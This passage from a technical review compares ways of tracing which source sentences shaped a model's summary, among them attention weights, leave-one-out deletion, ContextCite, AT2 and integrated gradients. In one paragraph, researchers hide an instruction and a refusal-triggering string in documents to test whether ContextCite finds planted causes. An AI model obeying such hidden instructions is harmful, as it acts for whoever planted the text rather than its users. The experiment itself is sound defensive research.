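The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them is conclusive. Their scores are also on different scales. MAP measures how well sentences are ranked, while F1 measures how well a chosen set matches the reference set and depends on the cut-off. Still, a ranking hardly better than chance is very unlikely to produce an F1 of about 90, so the choice of measure can't account for most of the gap.

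The source of the labels probably can't either. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a related project, traced the output of models that read text, images, audio and video. It also used language models to make reference labels, and had four people annotate a sample. On 61 summaries, the two sets of text labels agreed with an F1 score of 83, well short of perfect but far above chance. However, this comparison checked only the labels for *OmniTrace*, not those for ClinTrace.

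Architecture is a more plausible cause. PEGASUS's encoder mixes context from the whole article into the vector for each source word, whereas a decoder-only model mixes in only what came before the word, so its attention weights may stay closer to the words at those positions. This is conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because results also vary widely among decoder-only models. Yan and colleagues used the same method on summaries of conversations with images and got a text F1 score of 75.7 with Qwen2.5-Omni but only 30.6 with MiniCPM-o 4.5. Random labels scored about 11 and 12.

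The subject matter may also help attention in the medical study. Each sentence of a radiology report tends to describe a different finding, whereas news articles often return to the same events. Neither study tested whether this difference matters, but it might matter more than how closely a summary follows its source's wording. Radiology impressions often restate a finding almost word for word. In one ClinTrace example, a line that "ends at low SVC" (a large vein near the heart) becomes one that "terminates in low SVC". But PEGASUS's CNN/DailyMail summaries stay just as close to their source, and attention failed on them.

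The way the weights are combined can greatly affect accuracy. In the early version of the medical method, Yan and colleagues also tried assigning each new word to the sentence containing the single highest-weighted source word, instead of using a majority of the top three. F1 fell from 76 to about 12. They attribute this to the instability of single weights. Another possibility is that one source word gets the highest weight whatever the model is writing, as mBART's last source token does. Every new word would then be assigned to the sentence containing that source word. With the top three, two words from the correct sentence could still form a majority. SourceSum's average over all words lacks this safeguard, and a similar problem could explain why attention selected the last sentence of the Nigg article, though one example is weak evidence.

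### Summing or averaging over a sentence

SourceSum divides each sentence's total attention by its length, while ClinTrace uses the total. Suppose that one source sentence has 40 words with a weight of 0.01 each, and another has five words with a weight of 0.06 each:

| Source sentence | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words at 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 5 words at 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Summing and averaging the same attention weights can pick different source sentences. Summing favours long sentences. Averaging removes that advantage but can favour short ones, because a single large weight, on a full stop for instance, raises the average more in a sentence with fewer words.

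A later version of *OmniTrace* tested the choice directly. Qwen2.5-Omni answered questions from a set of text passages and images, and the researchers checked how far the ranking of these sources depended on their size:

| Ranking | Correlation of score with size | Size of top-ranked source (average source = 1) | Images among top-ranked sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed attention | +0.51 | 1.94 | 59% |
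| Averaged attention | −0.60 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Effect of removing each source | +0.09 | 1.62 | 48% |
| Evidence marked by people | +0.25 | 1.85 | 67% |

Both ways of combining attention give scores that depend on a source's size far more than the effect of removing the source does. The averaged scores are biased toward smaller sources, although people tended to mark larger ones. The bias is largest for images, because a model represents an image as many tokens.

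The researchers then deleted the two top-ranked sources and measured how much more the original answer's log-probability per token fell than when they deleted random sources. With Qwen2.5-Omni, the extra fall was 0.348 for summed attention and 0.224 for averaged attention. An extra fall of 0.348 means that each token's probability dropped, on average, to about 71% of its value after a random deletion. Summing also did better with the larger Qwen3-Omni (0.316 against 0.240). With MiniCPM-o, the difference was small for whole answers, but averaging was reliably better for single sentences (0.188 against 0.158).

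Averaging may therefore have hurt attention in SourceSum, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the near-chance result. In *OmniTrace*, averaged attention kept about two thirds of the effect for whole answers on Qwen2.5-Omni, even though images and text passages probably differ in size much more than sentences in a news article do. Suhara and Alikaniotis report only the averaged score. Rerunning their test with sums and with majority voting would show how much of the gap comes from averaging, and would need no new annotations.

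The embedding results are just as puzzling. Embedding similarity was one of the best methods in SourceSum and near chance in ClinTrace, but it came within about four points of attention in the early version of the same medical study. That version also used dialogues and radiology reports, so medical language alone can't explain the near-chance result, but the choice of embedding model or cut-off might. SourceSum needs no cut-off because it scores rankings. With a badly chosen cut-off, the method could cite nearly every sentence of a conversation about a single illness, or none. If that happened, attention's lead over embeddings in ClinTrace is weak evidence for attention, and its lead of about four points in the early version is more informative.

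### Attention as a warning of unsupported text

SourceSum excludes summaries that the marked sentences do not support. In ClinTrace, Yan and colleagues tried to detect unsupported text using attention weights. They gave each summary sentence a groundedness score, which is higher when its attention is concentrated on particular parts of the input, and compared these scores with a language model's judgments of whether the source supported each sentence. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.77 for one model and only 0.59 for the other, even though they had chosen how to combine the weights separately for each model.

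In one dialogue, a patient reported weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnosed a skin condition. The summary's first sentence, about the patient's complaints, scored 0.027. Its last sentence linked the condition to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody had mentioned, and scored 0.016. A warning on that last sentence could keep a doctor from ordering tests based on an invented connection.

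However, the scores in this summary fell steadily from the first sentence to the last, as they did in the summary of another dialogue, which also ended with an invented explanation. The researchers note that attention generally becomes more diluted as a model writes. A rule that always flagged the last sentence would have worked equally well in both examples, so a fair test would compare supported and unsupported sentences at the same position.

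The radiology examples show two further problems. The heading "IMPRESSION:", which the judge counted as unsupported, scored 0.034, apparently because the model was attending to the instruction to write an impression. In another report, a supported sentence about the heart and a partly inaccurate one about fluid around the lungs received the same score, 0.022.

*OmniTrace* offers a related measure, the total attention a model places on the sources when generating a sentence. This total correlated with how much the sentence depended on the sources at 0.60 for audio and for text with images, but only at 0.26 for video. A low total flagged Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers about audio with an AUROC of 0.74, but it did not work for other kinds of input or for MiniCPM-o, and a model can still misread a source it depends on heavily.

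An encoder–decoder's cross-attention can't provide this kind of warning because its weights over the source always sum to one, though they could be more or less concentrated.

### When people judge the links directly

Researchers can show people a summary sentence with its proposed sources and ask whether the sources support it, instead of collecting reference labels in advance. B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Where did you get that?* with analysts, who have to know the source of any information they report. The researchers' software linked sentences either by the similarity of their embeddings or with a model trained to recognise entailment. The study did not test attention.

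Three analysts judged links for 30 sentences from human-written news summaries. They found better support in the links from embeddings, but 10% of these links contradicted the summary, whether the software proposed one source sentence or three. For the entailment model, 0% of links contradicted the summary when the software proposed one sentence, and 7% did when it proposed three. Many of the contradictions involved sentences about the same subject at a different time, which had similar wording but different facts.

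B and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5's summaries of the full text with its paraphrases of extracts that separate software had selected. The links for the paraphrased extracts were better on all three datasets, with full support for at least 74% of sentences on news and cybersecurity reports and 58.9% on posts and articles about disasters. On news, 5.6% of the annotations recorded a contradiction, compared with 13.3% for summaries of the full text. Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the extracts for the news summaries typically had about five sentences and the analysts saw three of them, so the software was unlikely to choose badly.

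The judgements varied greatly from person to person. Among the general analysts who checked the cybersecurity summaries, one recorded 16 contradictions, another three and the third none. Among three security experts, the counts were one, two and 14. The guidelines allowed for some of this variation. In one of their examples, a summary sentence about turtle poachers in Malaysia was linked to a passage about poaching in Mexico, and judges could answer either way on whether the passage contradicts the sentence. Small differences between methods in such a study may therefore reflect who did the judging.

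### Agreement is not influence

SourceSum's annotators saw an article and a summary, but not how the model produced the summary. High agreement with their choices therefore shows that labels are plausible and usually point to supporting text. But neither high nor low agreement shows which text the model used.

In the first version of *OmniTrace*, Yan and colleagues tested whether their method follows the model's own decisions. They had Qwen2.5-Omni answer 200 multiple-choice questions about images and traced the sentence that gave each answer. In 93.8% of cases, attention pointed most strongly to the option the model had chosen, whether or not it was correct, which they took as strong evidence that the method does follow the model's decision. But a sentence that gives an answer will often repeat the letter or wording of the chosen option, in which case a text search would find the same option.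 The test also doesn't show what in the image led the model to choose that option.

The deletion tests in the later version compare human judgement and attention more directly. These figures are again the extra fall in log-probability per token, for answers drawn from text passages and images:

| Model | Deleting sources chosen by summed attention | Deleting sources marked by people |
|---|---|---|
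| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.348 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.316 | 0.267 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.105 | 0.334 |

The comparison is approximate, because people did not always mark two sources and the researchers compared each set with random sets of the same size. Still, for the two Qwen models, the sources chosen by attention had more influence than those people marked. Grading attention by its agreement with people would have counted some of these choices as errors. For MiniCPM-o, the human choices were a much better guide to influence than the model's attention. Yan and colleagues argue that agreement with human-marked evidence cannot be the main test of such labels.

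## Removing source text and watching the summary's probability

The deletion tests in *OmniTrace* are among the most direct ways to measure influence. A developer removes part of the document and has the model recalculate the probability of the original summary. The model receives that summary word by word rather than writing a new one, and the developer records the probability it gives each word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a sentence gives the probability of the sentence. The product is tiny (fourteen words at 0.5 each come to about 0.00006), so researchers usually add logarithms instead.

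The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one source sentence s at a time and scores it by how far the log-probability of the summary sentence Y falls:

drop(s) = log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | X without s)

SourceSum's perplexity gain is the same comparison on a different scale. Deletion scores can serve as relevance labels or as a standard for judging labels derived from attention.

### Grading labels by deletion

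DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, graded explanations of text classifiers with two measures. If R is the highlighted text and P is the probability of the classifier's original decision, then

comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without R)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(R alone)

Suppose the probability is 0.8 for the full text, 0.3 without the highlights and 0.7 for the highlights alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted text lowers the probability a lot, and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because keeping only that text lowers it very little. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues highlighted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results.

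Attention did poorly on comprehensiveness. On FEVER, where the classifier decides whether a text supports a claim, removing the words with the most attention lowered the probability by an average of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words. Removing the words ranked highest by LIME, which fits a simple model to a classifier's output on altered inputs, lowered it by 0.212. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention matched the text that people had marked far better than random scores did (0.525 against 0.074 on a measure of ranking), but removing the words with the most attention lowered the probability by only 0.010. The classifier for these questions was weak and may not have relied on any part of the passage, but the FEVER classifier was good.

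For generated text, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two related measures. Take the attention labels for sentence A of the ferry summary, which were 0.50, 0.08, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.07 for source sentences 1 to 5, and suppose the model gives A these log-probabilities:

| Source sentences kept | Sum of their labels | Log-probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | −8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.85 | −9 |
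| 1, 2, 5 | 0.65 | −14 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.45 | −13 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 0.20 | −20 |

The top-k drop is the fall in log-probability after removing the k sentences with the highest labels. Here the top two are sentences 1 and 3. Removing them leaves sentences 2, 4 and 5 and lowers the log-probability from −8 to −20, so the top-2 drop is 12. A method that picked sentences 1 and 4 would have a drop of only 5.

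The linear datamodeling score tests all the labels using random deletions. For each deletion, the sum of the remaining sentences' labels is the prediction. The score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, which compares only their order. If the last four rows of the table are the random deletions, the predicted order is correct except that the middle two are swapped. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

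### ContextCite: a linear model of random deletions

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every source sentence. The CNN/DailyMail articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used had 32 sentences on average and as many as 172. Their method, ContextCite, can manage with 32 runs however long the article is:

1. Delete each source sentence with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate the probability p of the summary sentence given what remains, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), known as the logit. Unlike a probability, a logit has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to predict with a sum.
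3. Repeat this at least 32 times, then fit a linear model to the results: logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d·v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if source sentence i was kept and 0 if not.
4. Use the weights w₁ to w_d as the relevance labels.

The fitting procedure, LASSO, minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This works because most statements depend on only a handful of source sentences, as the researchers found when they counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the article's length. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the variation, and the effect of removing both was about the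 sum of their separate effects. A summary sentence that depends on nothing in the document can get weights near zero for every source sentence.

The researchers compared methods on up to 1,000 examples each from CNN/DailyMail and two question-answering datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, semantic similarity, and attention averaged over all heads and layers. On the same task and with the same averaging, attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini.

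Testing a deletion method with more deletions leaves open whether it finds real causes. A better test is to plant a cause and check whether the method finds it. When the researchers hid an instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, ContextCite gave the instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one exception, the researchers had planted a string of characters in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave its top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused the article without the planted string. A measure of support could not have found the sentence about the protester, because a refusal has no content for a document to support.

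### AT2: learning which heads to use

Thirty-two extra runs for every summary is still expensive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, to predict the results of deletions from weights that the model has already computed. It gives each attention head a coefficient θ and scores a source sentence s by

score(s) = the sum of θₕ · Aₕ(s) over all heads h in all layers

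Aₕ(s) is the head's attention to s, added up over the words of s and averaged over the words of the summary sentence. If all the coefficients were equal, this would be averaged attention, and that is where training starts. It then goes as follows:

1. Have the model respond to 2,000 training examples, and record every head's attention.
2. For each example, hide random halves of the source text 32 times and calculate the probability of the original response each time.
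3. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the text left visible correlate as closely as possible with the logits of those probabilities.
4. Keep the coefficients. For a new summary, multiply each head's attention by its coefficient and add up.

Suppose one attention head gives source sentence 1 a weight of 0.7 and sentence 5 a weight of 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads ranks sentence 5 above sentence 1, by 0.45 to 0.40. If deletions in the training examples show that the first head tends to give high weight to influential text and the second doesn't, the heads' coefficients might be 0.9 and 0.05. Sentence 1 then scores 0.635 and sentence 5 scores 0.13.

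Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 summaries. After that, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights.

The researchers tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets. For both models, it beat averaged attention and gradients on the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, and it did about as well as ContextCite with many deletions. Its advantage over averaged attention was largest for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

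Those results are averages over all four datasets, of which only CNN/DailyMail involves summarising. Two randomly chosen CNN/DailyMail articles show the same difference between the models. In the table, a method picks a sentence if its score is more than a fifth of that method's top score:

| Article and model | Sentences picked with 256 deletions | AT2 | Averaged attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton's expected campaign, Phi-3.5-mini | 5 | 5, of which 3 match | 3, of which 1 matches |
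| An attack by a car thief, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 6, of which 4 match | About a dozen, including all 5 |

For Phi-3.5-mini, averaged attention selected three sentences, one of which was a joke about a sequel to "50 Shades of Grey". For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged attention selected the right sentences but mixed them with others, such as an appeal for witnesses.

So the attention weights contain the information needed to predict the effects of deletions, but averaging the weights can lose it. A developer has to choose the useful heads separately for each model. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were spread across the layers.

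AT2 has some advantage in this comparison because it was trained to make its summed scores correlate with the effects of random deletions, and the linear datamodeling score measures nearly the same thing on new text. Averaged attention had no such training. The comparison is fair evidence that AT2 generalises to new documents, but it can't show that deletion is the right measure of influence. A more independent check used HotpotQA, where a question depends on two passages among several distractors. When the model answered again with only the top-ranked passages, AT2's ranking improved the answers more than rankings from averaged attention or from 32 deletions per question.

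Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that attention is limited as an explanation, even with well-chosen heads, because it helps produce a whole distribution over possible next words. A model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to text relevant to both, and the attention weights don't distinguish which of that text supported the word it wrote.

Llama and Phi are both decoder-only models. The nearest comparison for an encoder–decoder is SourceSum, where PEGASUS's averaged cross-attention correlated only weakly with perplexity gain. Averaging may have obscured a usable signal in individual heads, as it did with Phi, or PEGASUS's heads may have held no such signal. Fitting a coefficient to each cross-attention head would show which explanation is right, and an encoder–decoder has everything AT2's procedure requires.

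### When two sentences state the same fact

Suppose an article gives the length of the ferry repairs twice, and the model's probability for "six weeks" is as follows:

| Article contains | Probability of "six weeks" |
|---|---|
| Both sentences | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.58 |
| Only the first | 0.57 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing either sentence alone lowers the probability by 0.02 or 0.03, so both look nearly irrelevant under leave-one-out. Removing both lowers it by 0.55, which shows that the model depends on the fact they state. Leave-one-out would therefore make an attention label on either sentence look wrong.

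Faster versions of leave-one-out have the same problem, because even a perfect approximation would still score both sentences as unimportant. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation in several ways, including substituting a smaller model for the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score at once.

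ContextCite does better because its random deletions sometimes remove both sentences. If all four combinations in the table are equally common, an ordinary linear fit to the logits gives the two sentences weights of about 1.65 and 1.70, so both get a label. But the fitted model predicts that removing one sentence would cut the probability from 0.77 to about 0.38, when it actually barely changes. The labels also weaken as the number of copies grows, because with four copies, each one matters only when the other three are missing, which happens in one deletion out of eight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this failure and suggest setting aside a few deletions for each document to check how well the linear model predicts them.

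The problem occurs in real news articles. In the CNN/DailyMail article about the car thief, a sentence listing the victim's injuries appears twice in almost the same words, and so does one about him leaving a family party.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the effect in question answering over long documents with charts and tables. They took questions whose answer appeared in more than one place, and covered either the location that the dataset marked as correct or every location they could find. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the marked location was covered, but not when every known location was. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, so the percentages are rough, but the effect is large in every model. When they ran ContextCite on one of the models, the marked passage had an average rank of 13.0 if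 the fact appeared elsewhere and 2.7 if it didn't. The copies together received about as much credit as a single passage would have.

The remedy is to delete together all the sentences that state the same fact. Yuan and colleagues had a model find the copies and check each one, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all of them. Covering every passage that contained the same key words or numbers was just as effective at removing the answer, but it covered three times as much of the document. No pattern of deletions can show which copy the summarizer used, so if sentences 3 and 9 both give the length of the repairs, a reader still can't tell which of them "six weeks" came from.

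A developer could instead compare each drop with the others. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that ignores negative drops, divides each remaining drop by their total, and credits a passage if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. In the ferry example, the drops in log-probability are 0.03 and 0.05. If the other sentences have drops of zero, the shares are about 40% and 60%, and the rule credits both sentences. But if any drop is positive, at least one share reaches 1/k, so the rule credits a passage even when every drop is noise, much as softmax does.

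### Damaged text

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. In the ferry article, if source sentence 1 is removed, the "it" in "About 400 islanders use it" has nothing to refer to. The summary's probability may then fall partly because the article no longer makes sense.

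*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which deletion methods may give most of the credit to the question in a prompt, because removing it disrupts the answer whatever the evidence. Similarly, the opening sentence of an article might get extra credit for a summary because it introduces the people and places that the rest of the article mentions only briefly.

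AT2 hides text with a mask instead of deleting it, so no head in any layer can attend to the hidden words. The other words keep their original positions, though a pronoun such as "it" still has nothing to refer to if its referent is hidden. In an encoder–decoder, the mask has to cover the encoder as well. If it covered only the cross-attention, the decoder could still read facts from the hidden sentence that the encoder had spread to other positions.

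One can estimate the effect of damaging the document by removing unrelated text of the same size. Yuan and colleagues found that covering random lines changed only 4% to 10% of the answers, so damage alone can't explain their results. Retraining the model on shortened documents would make such inputs similar to its training data, but one would then be testing a different model from the one that wrote the summary.

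Earlier sentences in the summary can also hide a source sentence's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence depends on the document, but deleting the birth date from the document barely changes that sentence's probability, because "born in 1990" is still in the response. In the ferry summary, sentence A already mentions that the ferry is out of service when the model writes "A replacement boat" in sentence B. Source sentence 1 may therefore get a low score for B even though the information about the breakdown came from it.

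### Facts the model already knew

A small drop can also mean that the model knew the fact from training. Removing the whole document helps distinguish this from a case where the document repeats the fact. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores each sentence of a fixed answer with the full context, with one chunk removed, and with no context. In the example with two sentences about the repairs, removing either sentence causes a small drop, but removing the whole document causes a large one. For "Scotland's capital" in the book festival story, both drops would be small.

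The distinction is much less clear in practice. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested it with a different kind of intervention in *Cited but Unused*. They had models answer questions from retrieved passages, replaced a number such as a year throughout those passages with a false one, and asked again. They counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and as coming from memory if it repeated the original. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

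They then checked whether deletion could identify these claims. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.54–0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, run on one model, scored 0.51. Removing all the passages worked somewhat better, at 0.62–0.75. Measuring the change in probability only at the disputed number, instead of over the whole sentence, raised the range to 0.70–0.88.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results to deletion, which removes support for every possible answer at once. Replacing a number instead makes the passage and the model's memory support different answers. Replacement would also work for a summary. If someone changed "six weeks" to "nine weeks" in the ferry article and the new summary gave nine, the number must have come from the document. But the test covers only facts that are easy to replace, and larger models may detect the change. In about a quarter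 of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's output included the false number but also the real one and an objection to the source.

### Using influential sentences to write a better summary

Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, put ContextCite's labels to work. A model summarised a long document, ContextCite selected up to 30 sentences that had influenced the summary, and the model then wrote a new summary with instructions to rely on those sentences. The researchers compared this with sentences chosen by LexRank, which ignores the model, and with highlights that the model wrote itself. These are the results for US government reports:

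| Highlights from | Llama-3.1-8B: ROUGE-L | Consistency | Facts supported | Qwen3-8B: ROUGE-L | Consistency | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 78.8% | 43.1 | 48.0 | 90.0% |
| ContextCite | 44.1 | 59.8 | 76.9% | 46.6 | 56.3 | 88.3% |
| LexRank | 45.9 | 64.2 | 77.1% | 46.8 | 59.0 | 88.7% |
| The model itself | 47.2 | 65.7 | 83.4% | 47.2 | 65.7 | 91.1% |

ROUGE-L is a variant of ROUGE, and consistency is an automatic measure of how well the document's sentences entail the summary's. The last measure is factual support, for which GPT-4o-mini checked individual facts against the document. Highlighting ContextCite's selections raised consistency but left slightly fewer facts supported than using no highlights. LexRank did at least as well as ContextCite on every measure.

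This is no evidence that ContextCite chose the wrong sentences. It selects the sentences that shaped the first summary, including any the model misread or overrated, so a second summary based on them can repeat the same mistakes. Many of its selections from meeting transcripts were also uninformative out of context. In its own highlights, the model could rewrite a remark as a full statement that named the speaker, whereas ContextCite could only return the remark verbatim.

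## Cases where the highlighted sentence misleads

Removing source text can also show that the model did not need the source to produce a word. In *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, Xu and Durrett (2021) used this method to separate the words for which BART depends on an article from those it would have written anyway. They also examined individual summaries, some of which were false. When a summary is false, the relevance label may also be wrong, because it marks text the model did not use. If the label is correct, it gives the reader a chance to notice the error.

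### Which words needed the article

Xu and Durrett had BART summarise an article and recorded the probabilities it gave to every possible next word. They then computed the same probabilities in three reduced set-ups, each of which still received the summary so far. One was a plain language model, meaning BART before any training on summaries, with no article. Another was the trained summariser, also with no article. The last was the trained summariser with only part of the article. To compare two sets of probabilities, P and Q, they used

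D(P, Q) = the sum of |pᵢ − qᵢ| over all words i in the vocabulary

D, the difference between the two models' next-word probabilities, is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 2 when the models have no possible next word in common. One XSum summary reported that David Cameron had urged Londoners to vote Conservative and had called Labour's Sadiq Khan "Jeremy Corbyn's man". After "David", the full model gave "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 and the plain language model gave it 0.01, so D is at least 1.96. After "Sadiq", both models gave "Khan" a probability of 0.99, so D is at most about 0.02.

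Counting a distance below 0.5 as agreement with the full model, they sorted the word choices on XSum as follows:

| Type of word choice | Plain language model agrees | Summariser without article agrees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs little from the article | Yes | Yes | 17.6% |
| Depends on the article | No | No | 69.6% |
| Known from pre-training | Yes | No | 2.5% |
| Known from training on summaries | No | Yes | 2.1% |

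The remaining 8% or so fell between these groups. Half of the words that depended little on the article were prepositions and determiners such as "the".

Agreement shows that the model could have chosen the word without the article. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that the full model might still have reached it another way, such as by copying. Running a summariser on no input is also unusual, so they trained a second BART to write summaries without an article. Its most probable word matched that of the original BART, also run without an article, in only 55% of cases, so the boundaries between the groups are approximate.

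### Showing and hiding the highlighted text

Xu and Durrett tested which method best found the source text behind the XSum words that depended on the article. They showed the model only the highest-ranked sentences, or hid those sentences and showed the rest. The table gives the average loss, −log P, for the word the model had originally written. The loss was 0.92 with the whole article and 4.61 with none of it. A good ranking gives a low loss when the model sees only the chosen sentences and a high loss when they are hidden.

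| Method | Show 1 | Show 4 | Hide 1 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 2.99 | 1.93 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| First sentences of the article | 2.61 | 1.52 | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.97 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 2.44 |
| Attention | 1.93 | 1.23 | 1.59 | 2.45 |
| Gradient × input | 1.86 | 1.18 | 1.68 | 2.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.68 | 1.17 | 1.74 | 2.60 |

Integrated gradients did best overall, both here and when the researchers showed or hid single words. The method starts from a blank version of the article, usually one with every word masked, and moves towards the real one in small steps. It then combines the gradients computed at those steps. Attention scored lower than both gradient methods in every column, but much closer to them than to random choice.

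Attention did far better in Xu and Durrett's study than in SourceSum, where its result was near chance, although both studies averaged the scores over the words of a source sentence. Xu and Durrett used only the last layer of BART, ignored special tokens such as the start marker, and tested only words that needed the article. They also measured influence rather than agreement with annotators. Any of these differences could have improved attention's result.

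Showing the model a source word on its own and hiding that word from the full article can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the word matters. When the model saw only "minister" and its immediate neighbours, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. Hiding "minister" in the full article changed nothing, presumably because other clues remained, as with the ferry repairs, whose length was repeated. For "Sadiq", showing the highest-ranked source word, "Khan", on its own didn't help, but hiding it cut the probability from 0.97 to 0.38. A developer who ran only one of these tests would have dismissed one of the two source words.

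### Words the model would have written anyway

The model would have written "Khan" after "Sadiq" even without the sentence in the London election article that mentions "Mr Khan". Highlighting that sentence would still look right, because it does support the name. A ranking also puts something first even when no source word made a difference. For "Khan", leave-one-out ranked the source word "Jeremy" highest, although the probability of "Khan" stayed at 0.99 whether the researchers showed or hid "Jeremy". Attention weights have the same problem because they add up to one for every generated word.

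Here the explanation is wrong, but the summary is fine. The error would matter if the article were about some other Sadiq, because the model might still write "Khan" from its training, and the label would suggest that the name came from the article. Running the model without the article reveals words produced this way. Changing the surname in the article, as Abbas and colleagues did with numbers, is a stricter test.

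Some of these habits come from memorised text. Given the start of a CNN/DailyMail summary about a woman who wanted to emulate "Kylie", the plain language model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, while the summariser without the article gave 0.99 to "Min", the beginning of "Minogue". Xu and Durrett suspected that the language model had seen the articles or their summaries in pre-training. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and found matches for 512 of the dataset's 11,490 test examples, but they could not confirm which pages BART had trained on. On XSum, 0.5% of the training summaries open with a stock phrase about a "series of letters from African journalists", and the model reproduces it. A source sentence gets a high label for that phrase only because some sentence has to get one.

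Post-rationalised citations are the same kind of error. Wallat and colleagues point out that they are hard to spot because they can be factually correct. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that if models choose citations by shallow cues, such as names that appear in both the document and the question, readers get only the illusion that they can verify an answer.

### Weight on full stops and first tokens

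Attention can also be highest on a token that carries almost no information. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found this in a German–English translation model. For each output word, they took the source word with the highest cross-attention weight and compared this pairing with human alignments. In the layer that best matched the human alignments, 60.6% of the errors were of types in which the output word was paired with the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark.

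The model sometimes put high attention weight on the end marker or the final full stop. At least one of these tokens had value vectors with a length close to zero, so the weight on it added almost nothing to the decoder's state. The model put its weight there when the next word depended mainly on the translation so far, as "gentlemen" does after "ladies and". It used the end marker this way in four of five training runs and the final full stop in the fifth.

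Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had found the same pattern in BERT, an encoder-only model. Separator tokens, full stops and commas had large attention weights, but their vectors tended to be shorter where their weights were larger. Summarisers also give large weights to such tokens. In BART, the start token and full stops receive most of the attention, according to *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020).

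Full stops are a particular problem for sentence labels because attention on a full stop counts toward the source sentence it ends. Suppose the model is writing "of" in "out of service" and puts 0.6 of its attention weight on the full stop at the end of source sentence 5, the last in the ferry story, 0.3 on source sentence 1, and 0.1 elsewhere. Sentence 5 then gets the highest label, although it is about drivers having to wait and had nothing to do with the word. SourceSum's cross-attention ranking of the Nigg article put the last sentence first, which would fit this pattern.

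One can check for the problem by leaving out punctuation and special tokens, or by multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector, and seeing whether the labels change. Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero, which lowered the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 39.3%. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for vector length lowered it to 41.4%. Both error rates are still high, so these tokens are only part of the problem.

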